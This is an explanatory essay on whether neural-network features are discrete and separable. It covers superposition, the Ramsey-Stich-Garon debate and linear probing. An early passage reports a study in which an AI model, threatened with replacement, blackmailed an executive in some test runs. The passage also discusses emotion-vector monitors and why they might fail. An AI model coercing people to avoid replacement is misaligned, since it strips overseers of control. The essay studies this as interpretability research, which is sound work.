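# What counts as finding a discrete, causally separable feature in a neural network

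## What is a feature, and what would make one discrete?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes while producing its output. Its basic unit is the feature, an internal structure that correlates with some property of the input, such as the language of a text or the city it mentions, and that affects what the network does next. Researchers have reported millions of features in large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is less clear whether a feature is a discrete part of the network's workings, which can be present or absent without changing the other parts, or one of several convenient descriptions of a pattern spread over the whole network.

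In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a finding of this kind. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal numbers on these stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then used neutral text to clean up the results, which left one list of numbers per emotion, an "emotion vector". The "desperate" vector also affected the model's behaviour. In one set of tests, the model acted as an office email assistant and was given information that another system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early snapshot of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs, and more often when the researchers added the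 "desperate" vector to its internal numbers. Anthropic suggested measuring such vectors during training or use as an early warning of misbehaviour in its summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

A monitor that watches one number works only if the number rises for desperation and little else, and if it means the same thing in untested settings. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) give a reason to doubt the second condition in *Persona Perspectives*. They trained several kinds of classifier to read truthfulness and morality from a model's internal numbers. When they then prompted the model to adopt a political persona, the same classifiers gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements. Their result does not concern desperation, but an emotion monitor also relies on its readings keeping the same meaning across settings.

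An engineer who wants to turn desperation down also needs to do so without lowering anything else. In the blackmail tests, lowering the "nervous" vector made blackmail more frequent, so if desperation and nervousness fell together, their effects on blackmail would work against each other.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a component called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the list at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation as a sum. If one leaves aside a rescaling step, then

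list after layer ℓ = list after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output.

Each component adds to the list, so the list at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a layer computes for a given piece of text. Sofroniew and colleagues took their activations from the residual stream.

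Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that an activation had three numbers, and that desperation corresponded to the direction d = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), a vector of length 1. To read the feature from the activation h = (3, 0, 3), one multiplies entry by entry and adds up:

3 × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 3.

This is the dot product of h and d, which measures how far h extends along d. The activation (0, 3, 3) also gives 3, so two quite different activations can have the same dot product with d.

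Adding a multiple of d to h strengthens the feature. For example, adding 3d gives (5, 2, 4) and raises the reading for desperation from 3 to 6. The effect on other readings depends on the angles between their directions and d. Suppose the language of the text lies along (2/3, −1/3, −2/3), which is perpendicular to d. Its reading stays at 0. Suppose fear lies along (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), whose dot product with d is 8/9. Its reading rises from 3 to about 5.7, even though the intervention was meant to change only desperation. These numbers are invented, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that vectors for similar emotions do point in similar directions, with fear close to anxiety and sadness close to grief.

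*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to explain why researchers look for directions instead of individual numbers. If you multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix and adjust the next set of weights to undo the multiplication, the model computes exactly what it did before, but each entry in the vector holds a different number. Where this is possible, as in the residual stream, there is no reason to expect any particular entry to be meaningful. It is not possible inside an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single number, or neuron, responds to. Even so, a neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things.

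### What researchers call a feature

In work on image networks, a feature was often a neuron, such as one that responds to curves. In work on language models, it is more often a direction. It can also be an entry in a "dictionary" of directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few such entries. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) reports that about twelve million interpretable features were found this way in one model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that turning it up made the model talk about the bridge. A feature can also be a node in a circuit, a diagram of which internal parts pass information to which others to produce a behaviour.

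"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". They also consider counting only properties that humans understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may well rely on chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They prefer to count properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply because nobody has built such a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature much more broadly, as any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue) of the space in which the network's representations lie. They treat whether a subspace means anything as a separate empirical question.

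Barez and colleagues settle on an intermediate definition, in which a feature of a concept is a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition usefully requires evidence from both correlation and intervention. It does not require that changing the feature leave other features unchanged, or that the feature be the only structure of its kind. Barez and colleagues say explicitly that a direction that makes a model refuse requests need not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal. A finding can therefore satisfy the definition without establishing that the feature is discrete.

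Some of the confusion comes from using the word "feature" for two different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes means something inside the model and sometimes a property of the input. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the vehicle is a direction in activation space and the content is the bridge itself. Researchers can identify the vehicle correctly and still be wrong about the content. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, cites an example from research on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for representations of the form "black has a piece here", but the network represented the squares relative to the player whose turn it was, as in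 "the present player has a piece here".

An activation exists only while the network processes a particular text, whereas the weights, the fixed numbers set by training, persist from one text to the next and determine which activations arise. A model that can complete "The capital of France is" has something stored in its weights even while it processes a recipe and no activation has anything to do with France. Calling a representation functionally discrete means claiming both that training or editing could add or remove it individually and that it could be active or idle individually, while other representations stay as they are. Evidence about activations does not automatically apply to what the weights store.

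In the emotion study, for example, Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting internal signal of a character's emotional state and did not find a convincing one. The emotion vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current text. The researchers acknowledge that the model could still keep track of a character's state by retrieving, through attention, what it had computed for earlier tokens.

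### Local and distributed codes

Neuroscientists and philosophers were asking how networks divide up their representations long before language models existed. In 1990, a group of philosophers argued that distributed networks contain no discrete representations at all. That argument depends heavily on what "distributed" means. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from Anthropic, uses a set of examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 to argue that the word covers two different things.

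The task is to represent coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. Six colours and six shapes give 36 possible objects. The four codes compare as follows.

| Code | How it represents a green square | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | one neuron that stands for green squares only | 36 |
| Semi-local | a "green" neuron and a "square" neuron | 12 |
| Semi-distributed | two of four colour neurons (A and B for green), two of four shape neurons (E and F for square) | 8 |
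| Dense | an arbitrary on-off pattern over all the neurons | 6 |

Olah argues that the second and last rows of the table differ from the first in unrelated ways, so the table is not a scale from less to more distributed. The semi-local code spreads the green square over two neurons, but each neuron has its own meaning, which stays the same from object to object. He calls this composition. The dense code stores whole objects as overlapping patterns, and a single neuron in it has no particular meaning. This is superposition, which means storing more items than there are neurons or dimensions.

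The local code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time by switching on two neurons. The semi-local code would switch on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", but it would switch on the same four neurons for a blue circle and a red square. The semi-distributed code combines composition with superposition, and it works as long as only one colour is present. If green is A and B and yellow is C and D, then green and yellow together switch on all four colour neurons, as would a colour coded as A and C together with one coded as B and D.

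A representation is local if one or a few units carry it and nothing else. It is distributed if a pattern over many units carries it and each of those units also helps carry other representations. The "green" neuron in the semi-local code is therefore a local representation of green, even though the representation of the green square as a whole is spread across neurons. Composition is compatible with discrete parts because it combines them, but superposition might not be.

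A feature can be spread over many neurons and still be separable from other features. If we rotate the whole space of the semi-local code so that "green" lies along a slanted direction involving all twelve neurons, every neuron takes part in representing several colours and shapes. The twelve directions are still perpendicular, so we can change the amount of green without altering the reading for square. Olah treats this as a trivial sense of "distributed", but it shows that we cannot infer that representations are tangled just because individual neurons look tangled.

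### The arithmetic of superposition

At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be perpendicular to one another, but far more fit if they may overlap a little. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their overlap is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and a typical overlap is 1/√d.

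*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) examined language models with activations of up to 4,096 numbers. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap between two feature directions is 1/64, so one feature active at strength 1 shifts the reading of any other by about that much, up or down. The shifts from many active features partly cancel, so k of them produce a disturbance of about √k/64. With 100 active features the disturbance is about 0.16, which is tolerable against a signal of 1. With 4,096 it is about 1, which is as large as the signal and makes the reading unreliable.

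Superposition thus depends on sparsity, meaning that only a small share of the features is active at any moment. If features are sparse, there is room for many of them. A standard bound on random vectors implies that 4,096 dimensions can hold about 28,000 directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.1, and at least ten billion if overlaps of up to 0.15 are allowed.

Elhage and colleagues built very small networks to test whether training produces such an arrangement. In the simplest case, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon.

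The pentagon shows both how superposition works and how it fails. If the five arrows have length 1, a feature that is fully on produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. The last step of the network turns negative values into zero, which removes the −0.81s, and a negative offset of 0.31 removes the 0.31s. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are fully on at once, their false readings add up to 0.62, which is too large for that offset to cancel. Elhage and colleagues measure this interference by adding up the squared overlaps of a feature with all the others. The sum is 0 for a feature perpendicular to the rest. If it is 1 or more, some combination of other features can produce as strong a reading as the feature itself would when fully on, and for the pentagon the sum is 1.5.

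Superposition is known to occur in these small networks because the experimenters chose the features and could check how each was represented. It remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. We would expect superposition to produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

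### Four claims about a feature

Researchers who report a feature may be claiming any of four things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that a simple classifier, called a probe, can decode the property from the activations. Suppose the third number in every activation is 1 for French text and 0 for English, and all later layers multiply that number by zero. A probe will identify the language without error, even though the network never uses that number. Real cases are less clear-cut, but Barenholtz shows how little decoding may require. He took stories written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it, and replaced the language model's activations with averages of fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text. The emotions could still be decoded with good accuracy. Barenholtz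 acknowledges that this does not affect the experiments that changed the model's behaviour. But it does mean that we cannot tell from decoding alone whether activations represent desperation or only record the words that go with it.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so that an intervention, a deliberate change to the activation during a run, changes the output as one would expect from the content. The blackmail experiment is evidence for this kind of claim. Yet a network can use information that nobody can change in isolation. Suppose later layers read an object's colour from the dense code in the table, which assigns patterns to objects arbitrarily. The network uses the colour, but switching any one neuron produces either the pattern for another object, often one that also differs in shape, or a pattern that stands for nothing. No fixed change to the six neurons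 turns every red object into the blue object of the same shape.

The third claim is that the feature is separable, meaning that someone can change it without changing what the other representations do. In the three-number example, desperation is separable from language but not from fear. The available data limit which features a method can separate. Joshi and colleagues note that if a text's topic and sentiment always vary together in the examples a method learns from, what it recovers won't reflect either one separately.

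Even a separable feature may fail the fourth claim, that the unit is the network's own and not a product of the method. In Olah's local code, each coloured shape has its own neuron. A probe can detect "red" by adding up the six neurons for red objects. An experimenter can also swap the values of those six neurons with those of their blue counterparts, and every red object becomes blue while keeping its shape. Colour is decodable, used and separable. Yet the code represents only red circles, red squares and so on, not red itself, and the experimenter did the grouping.

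Williams and colleagues doubt that the fourth claim always has a definite answer. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without assuming that one of these is the true way to divide up an animal, and a network may likewise allow several decompositions, each good for a different purpose. This is a good reason not to assume a unique list of features, but it doesn't make all groupings equally good. For example, the local and semi-local codes have different numbers of neurons and different abilities, and only one of them has a neuron for red. We can check this directly because the codes are so small. Nobody has a list of features to check against for a language model, so the evidence has to be indirect.

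## Why did philosophers deny that distributed networks contain discrete representations?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory worked like a certain kind of neural network, there would be no such things as beliefs. They claimed that common sense treats a belief as a separate item that a person can gain, lose, use or leave unused, and that such networks contain nothing of that sort.

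Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that posits beliefs, much as chemists once posited phlogiston to explain burning. A theory can be badly wrong even though the things it posits exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but his planets were real. Chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist because their new theory contained nothing that anyone could plausibly identify with it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling such cases apart and must rely on judgement. To show that beliefs would turn out not to exist, they had to show that the networks contain nothing close enough to a belief, so their argument depends heavily on which properties they take beliefs to have.

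### Henry, Clouseau and propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the claims that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and play a causal role in producing other beliefs and, ultimately, behaviour. The claim about meaning is strong, because common sense treats everyone who holds a given belief as alike in some way that matters to psychology. For example, people who believe that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and who then learn that there is snow, typically come to believe that the train will be late. This generalisation identifies the beliefs only by what they are about.

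The paper illustrates discreteness with a man called Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This story makes sense to us, so we must think that a person can lose a single belief. Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that beliefs are independent in every respect. A person must know something about keys and refrigerators to believe that the keys are in the refrigerator, and when Henry learns where they are, he may also conclude that they aren't in his jacket.

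Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks the story needs a further qualification. In her version, Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone. He then also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone, so he loses a small cluster of beliefs. Similarly, when someone tests a network for discreteness by removing a fact, some of the changes elsewhere are damage, while others simply follow from the loss of that fact.

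In the other story, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. Common sense allows that he may have used only his belief about the train, even though he had long known about the hotel, or only his belief about the hotel, or both. It also assumes that there is normally a fact about which of these happened. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich adopts Clark's name for this assumption, the principle of individual efficacy.

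Henry's story is about what a mind stores, and Clouseau's is about what it uses on one occasion. A system could pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might use all its stored facts whenever it answers a question, even though each fact could be deleted separately.

Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Most earlier models of memory passed both tests. In a semantic network, a type of model from the 1960s, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" and leave everything else in place. A search through the network may also finish without activating that node, in which case the proposition played no part in the search.

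### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that does a similar job without such nodes. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. They coded short sentences about animals as strings of sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its connection weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a fixed range. The output unit then does the same with the four hidden values. If x stands for the inputs, h for the hidden values, w and v for the weights, b and c for the biases and σ for the squeezing function, then

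hⱼ = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ) and output = σ(c + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ).

An output near 1 counts as "true" and an output near 0 as "false". The training set had sixteen sentences, ten true ("Cats have paws", "Fish have gills") and six false ("Fish have legs", "Dogs have scales"). Backpropagation, a standard training procedure, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. When it receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12).

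The code for "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, each of which feeds all four hidden units. Six of the eight are also on for "Dogs have paws", and two are on for every sentence in the set. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that each weight helps to encode many propositions and that each answer draws on many weights. They say it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have paws" played a causal role when it evaluated "Dogs have fur", although the same question has an answer in a semantic network.

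Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, we could point to the extra node. Networks A and B differ in many places, but according to Ramsey and colleagues, we can't single out any of these differences as the representation of the new fact. This comparison is weaker than it looks because training normally starts from random weights, so two runs on the same sixteen sentences can also end with different weights throughout. Teaching Network A the extra sentence and then examining what had changed would be more informative.

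The two networks are also part of an argument about meaning. Both store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly more or fewer sentences. Ramsey and colleagues claim that these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe and use in a law. If so, "believes that dogs have fur" would not pick out a real psychological kind. Later work casts some doubt on this. In a 2000 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell compared networks of different structures trained on the same task and found that, by their measures, the networks developed strongly similar activation patterns. However, this similarity is between whole sets of patterns and does not identify a shared state for any single proposition.

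Network A might also lack separate records because its codes allow a single rule to give the right answer to all seventeen sentences. The eight-digit property codes contain two ones for scales, fins and gills, three for eggs, four for fur, paws and legs, and six for fleas. Sentences about dogs and cats are true when the property's code has four or more ones and false when it has two. Sentences about fish are true when the code has two or three ones and false when it has four or more. The third digit of the animal code distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. Two hidden units are enough to compute the rule, one that responds to a dog or cat with a high count and one that responds to a fish with a low count.

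The same rule would explain why the network accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", two sentences outside its training set. Ramsey and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the network can generalise. We would have to examine the weights to know whether the network learned the rule. But a network that can work out every answer from one rule doesn't need sixteen separate records, so we could learn little from their absence about how networks store facts that follow from no rule, such as the location of Henry's keys.

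### What the thesis does and does not claim

Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if models like Network A are right about human memory, then there are no beliefs. They thought it too early to say whether the models were right. They also expected some readers to conclude instead that the models must be wrong, since people obviously have beliefs.

Because the thesis is a conditional, it is hard to attack by pointing out how poor the models are. Some critics doubted that such a network could learn thousands of propositions. Others noted that we can simply tell Henry where his keys are, whereas Network A would need extensive retraining to learn one new fact. The reply was that a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so Ramsey and colleagues "win by default" if the models fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related objection, that networks in which signals travel only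 from input to output are too weak to explain even short-term memory. This objection does not refute the conditional either, but it makes it less interesting, because we want to know whether beliefs could be absent from a network that can do what people do.

The "if" part has three conditions. The network must encode information in a widely distributed way, its individual hidden units must be hard to interpret as symbols, and its makers must offer it as a theory of thinking itself. A network that only showed how brain cells carry out the operations of a more traditional model would be compatible with that model, which could still include beliefs.

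Ramsey and colleagues use "widely distributed" to mean that we cannot isolate the representation of a particular proposition in the units, weights and biases. A network that is distributed in this sense lacks discrete representations by definition. In the more usual sense, representations need only be spread over shared units, and they can still be discrete, as the rotated code for coloured shapes shows. Network A's shared weights and units show that it is distributed in this weaker sense, but not that its representations are impossible to isolate.

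### Three places where a belief might be

The obvious objection is that discrete representations exist in the network but are hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues consider a computer running a word processor. It may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so someone reading the memory would struggle to find it. Yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. The critic suggests that a network might encode propositions in a similar way.

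Ramsey and colleagues concede that a distributed network might contain a code for discrete representations, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They add that the burden of proof lies with the critic, since a bare possibility is no reason to believe in the code. This was a fair way to assign the burden in 1990, but it means that their claim about networks rests on nobody having found such a code, and a search could overturn it. The example also shows that a representation can be discrete without sitting in one place, so a proposed code should not be rejected because it uses scattered parts.

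Another proposal was to identify the belief that dogs have fur with the activation pattern (21, 75, 73, 12). Each sentence produces its own pattern, which we can treat as a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it, but a network has a given pattern only while it processes the relevant input. A person also has many beliefs at once, whereas a network has at most one pattern at a time.

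The point about duration shows that activation patterns cannot be all of what someone believes over the years. The point about number is weaker, because one pattern can represent several things together, as when a "green" neuron and a "square" neuron are both on. Egan questions whether we should expect the same kind of state to explain both lasting beliefs and the thoughts active at a given moment. Traditional models don't explain both in the same way either. Their defenders usually reserve explicit symbols for thoughts in use and treat most lasting beliefs as dispositions, or tendencies to produce such symbols when needed.

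The remaining proposal treats a belief as a network's disposition to produce a pattern of activation. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even when it is dry, and Network A is disposed to produce the pattern for "Dogs have fur" even when it is processing something else. The disposition therefore lasts, as a belief should. Ramsey and colleagues reply with the Clouseau example. Suppose a network representing his situation has one disposition for the train and another for the hotel, and it produces the conclusion that the butler is lying. They see no way to make sense of the claim that the train disposition took part and the hotel disposition did not, because the same weights underlie both. They call such dispositions functionally inseparable.

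The argument depends mainly on this reply, because the other proposals fail requirements that dispositions meet. The reply depends on the inference that dispositions cannot be separated if they share the same weights, and critics in the 1990s focused on that inference.

### Can shared weights carry separate facts?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, identify the assumption behind the denial that distributed networks contain discrete representations. The assumption is that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Forster and Saidel claim to have a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread out.

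A made-up network with only two weights shows how the assumption can fail. It has two inputs, one output and no hidden units, and its weights are 3 and 1. For the input (1, 1) the output is 3 + 1 = 4, and for the input (1, −1) it is 3 − 1 = 2. Call these two stored facts. Both weights are needed for both facts, and both are in use whenever the network answers. But we can write the pair of weights as a sum:

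(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

When the input is (1, 1), every connection is active, but the part of the sum that comes from (1, −1) contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the output. If we delete that part, the weights become (2, 2). The output for (1, 1) is still 4, while the output for (1, −1) falls to 0. We have changed both weights but removed exactly one fact, as in Henry's case. We can also say definitely which fact produced the output for (1, 1), as in Clouseau's case.

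Two weights can store only two independent facts, so the network's other outputs change along with them. The input (1, 0) lies halfway between the other two, so its output is the average of theirs, which is 3. Deleting the fact about (1, −1) lowers it to 2. Whether a network's representations are discrete can therefore depend on how much it has to store. It also depends on how we divide up the weights. We could write (3, 1) as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but removing either part would change the outputs for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The useful division is the one that matches the inputs the network has to tell apart.

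Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel on his own. His main criticism was that no part of their model is both causally discrete and truly distributed. If he is right about their model, it is not a counterexample, but the criticism does not apply to every possible network. In the two-weight case, the part of the sum that stores a fact is spread over both weights, and each weight holds some of both facts, so that part is distributed in the ordinary sense. If "truly distributed" excluded anything we can isolate, the thesis would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about which networks it applies to. On the argument about meaning, Ramsey said he was more inclined to agree with his critics, and he offered a revised version of what the original paper should have said.

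Clark tried to show that individual beliefs can cause actions even if they are not separate states. As Stich reports the proposal, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. By this test, the first belief caused the call and the second did not, even if the storage is, in Clark's phrase, "inextricably mushy".

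Stich objects that the test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau inferred from his belief about the train that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. This is a serious problem for defining causation by what would have happened otherwise, but it is less serious for an experimenter who can control the belief about the hotel. If we could remove the belief about the train and keep the belief about the hotel idle, the inference should disappear. To do that, we would need to know which state of the system corresponds to the belief about the hotel, so Clark's test cannot replace the search for separate states in such cases.

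### Is common sense committed to discreteness?

Other critics granted that nobody could readily identify symbols inside the network but denied that this threatened the existence of beliefs. Egan gives the most detailed version of this reply. She accepts that something like propositional modularity describes the common-sense view of beliefs, but denies that this view also requires each belief to correspond to a discrete structure in a lower-level theory, such as a theory of networks.

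Her analogy is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat it as a discrete item with its own effect on the body, and she argues that they would still be right to do so even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene had no discrete role in biochemistry. The example is a poor fit, because biochemists trace the disease to a change in a single letter of the DNA that codes for part of haemoglobin. The sentence in the word processor is a better example, because it is a discrete item for the person editing the text however the memory chips are arranged.

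Egan also notes that children can use the concepts of belief, desire and intention competently by the age of six or seven, yet she finds no evidence that they have any view about how the mind stores beliefs. Adults largely agree about who believes what, while knowing little or nothing about the mechanisms involved. She infers that people ordinarily assume beliefs are internal causes with meaning, but assume nothing about how they are built. She makes the same reply to the philosopher Martin Davies, who held that a single inner state must underlie every use of a concept. On her view, some discoveries could still contradict common sense. If Martians moved someone's limbs and mouth by remote control, that person's behaviour would not come from his own beliefs, however normal it seemed.

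Bogdan (2015) goes further and denies that common sense offers a theory of the mind's design. He regards common sense about the mind as a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people. Stich later doubted that "there are no beliefs" is either true or false, because he thought that when a theory is seriously mistaken about the things it posits, there may be no fact about whether its words still refer to anything.

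These replies may well protect beliefs from elimination, but they do so by loosening the connection between beliefs and the structure of the network. They don't show that Network A has discrete representations. Someone could accept everything Egan says about common sense and still agree with Ramsey and colleagues that no part of the network stands for dogs having fur. If the network did contain a hidden discrete code, their claim about networks would be false even if ordinary people had never cared about discreteness.

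### What an experiment could test

The claim about networks is the part of the argument that later methods could test, because an experimenter can read and overwrite every number in an artificial network. Nobody can do this with Henry's brain. To meet the demand in Henry's story, the experimenter would have to find a change to the weights that removes or adds one fact, then check a wide range of other facts. Anything that follows from the altered fact, such as Egan's example of being unreachable by phone, should change with it, while unrelated facts should stay the same. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the experimenter might have divided up the weights in the wrong way.

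The demand in Clouseau's story is harder to meet. The experimenter must show that one representation contributed to the output on a particular occasion while another, which could have led to the same output, did not. For the reason Stich gives, the experimenter must measure or control the alternatives as well as delete a representation and observe the output.

Testing the demand about shared meaning requires comparing networks. If the state that stands for a proposition in one network has a recognisable counterpart in others trained separately, then the networks said to represent that dogs have fur share more than their answers. Because beliefs last, evidence from activations alone cannot meet all of Ramsey and colleagues' demands. A pattern that appears when a network processes a sentence might be a discrete representation at that moment, but the experimenter would still have to explain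 what in the weights lets the network produce it again.

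## Does a successful probe show that the network has the feature?

Ramsey and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who thought a distributed network might contain a hidden code for separate items of information. The simplest way to look for such a code is to train a probe to read some property of the text from the network's activations. Even a probe that is nearly always right does not prove that the network represents the property, because its accuracy may come from its own training or from something else that tends to accompany the property.

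### How a linear probe works

A researcher runs many labelled texts through the network and records the activation for each. The network's weights stay fixed from then on, and only the probe learns. For a property with two values, such as French or English, a linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p:

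s = w · h + b, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose that each activation has two numbers and that a probe for French has w = (1, −1) and b = 0. A French text with activation (3, 1) gets a score of 2, so the probe gives French a probability of 0.88. An English text with activation (1, 2) gets a score of −1, so the probe gives French a probability of 0.27. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct label, here 0.13 for the French text and 0.31 for the English one. Training adjusts w and b until the average penalty stops falling. The trained w is a direction in activation space, so people can easily mistake a good probe for a feature.

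The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. Raw accuracy can mislead because some properties are easy to guess. In one set of experiments in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a linear probe identified types of named entity (people, places and so on) with 93.5% accuracy, but always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1%. A probe for the beginnings of phrases scored only 85.1%, but that was far above the 59.3% from always giving the most common label.

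Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. But the input text already contains all the information that could be extracted from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, so we would learn more about the probe than about the network from its success.

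A linear probe can compute less on its own, but it can still add up the activations of separate neurons, such as the six "red" neurons in the local code for coloured shapes. It can also pick up the wrong property. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes probes by Levinstein and Herrmann that separated true statements from false ones well, except when the statements contained negations. Some probes then did worse than chance.

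### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

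| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but could memorise almost any set of tags, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and knowing the word makes its part of speech much easier to guess.

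Critics questioned whether the control task was a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identifies a more basic problem. Activations usually record which word is present, and the word determines its random label, so the activations can contain the answer that control tasks assume they lack. A high control score therefore need not come entirely from what the probe has learned. The paper's own method, which replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt, scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in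 the same paper suggested the opposite.

Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes on the same activations than as an absolute score. It also does little to distinguish a property from others that correlate with it. A probe that detects something correlated with truth, rather than truth itself, will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, just as a probe for truth would. Barez and colleagues are therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

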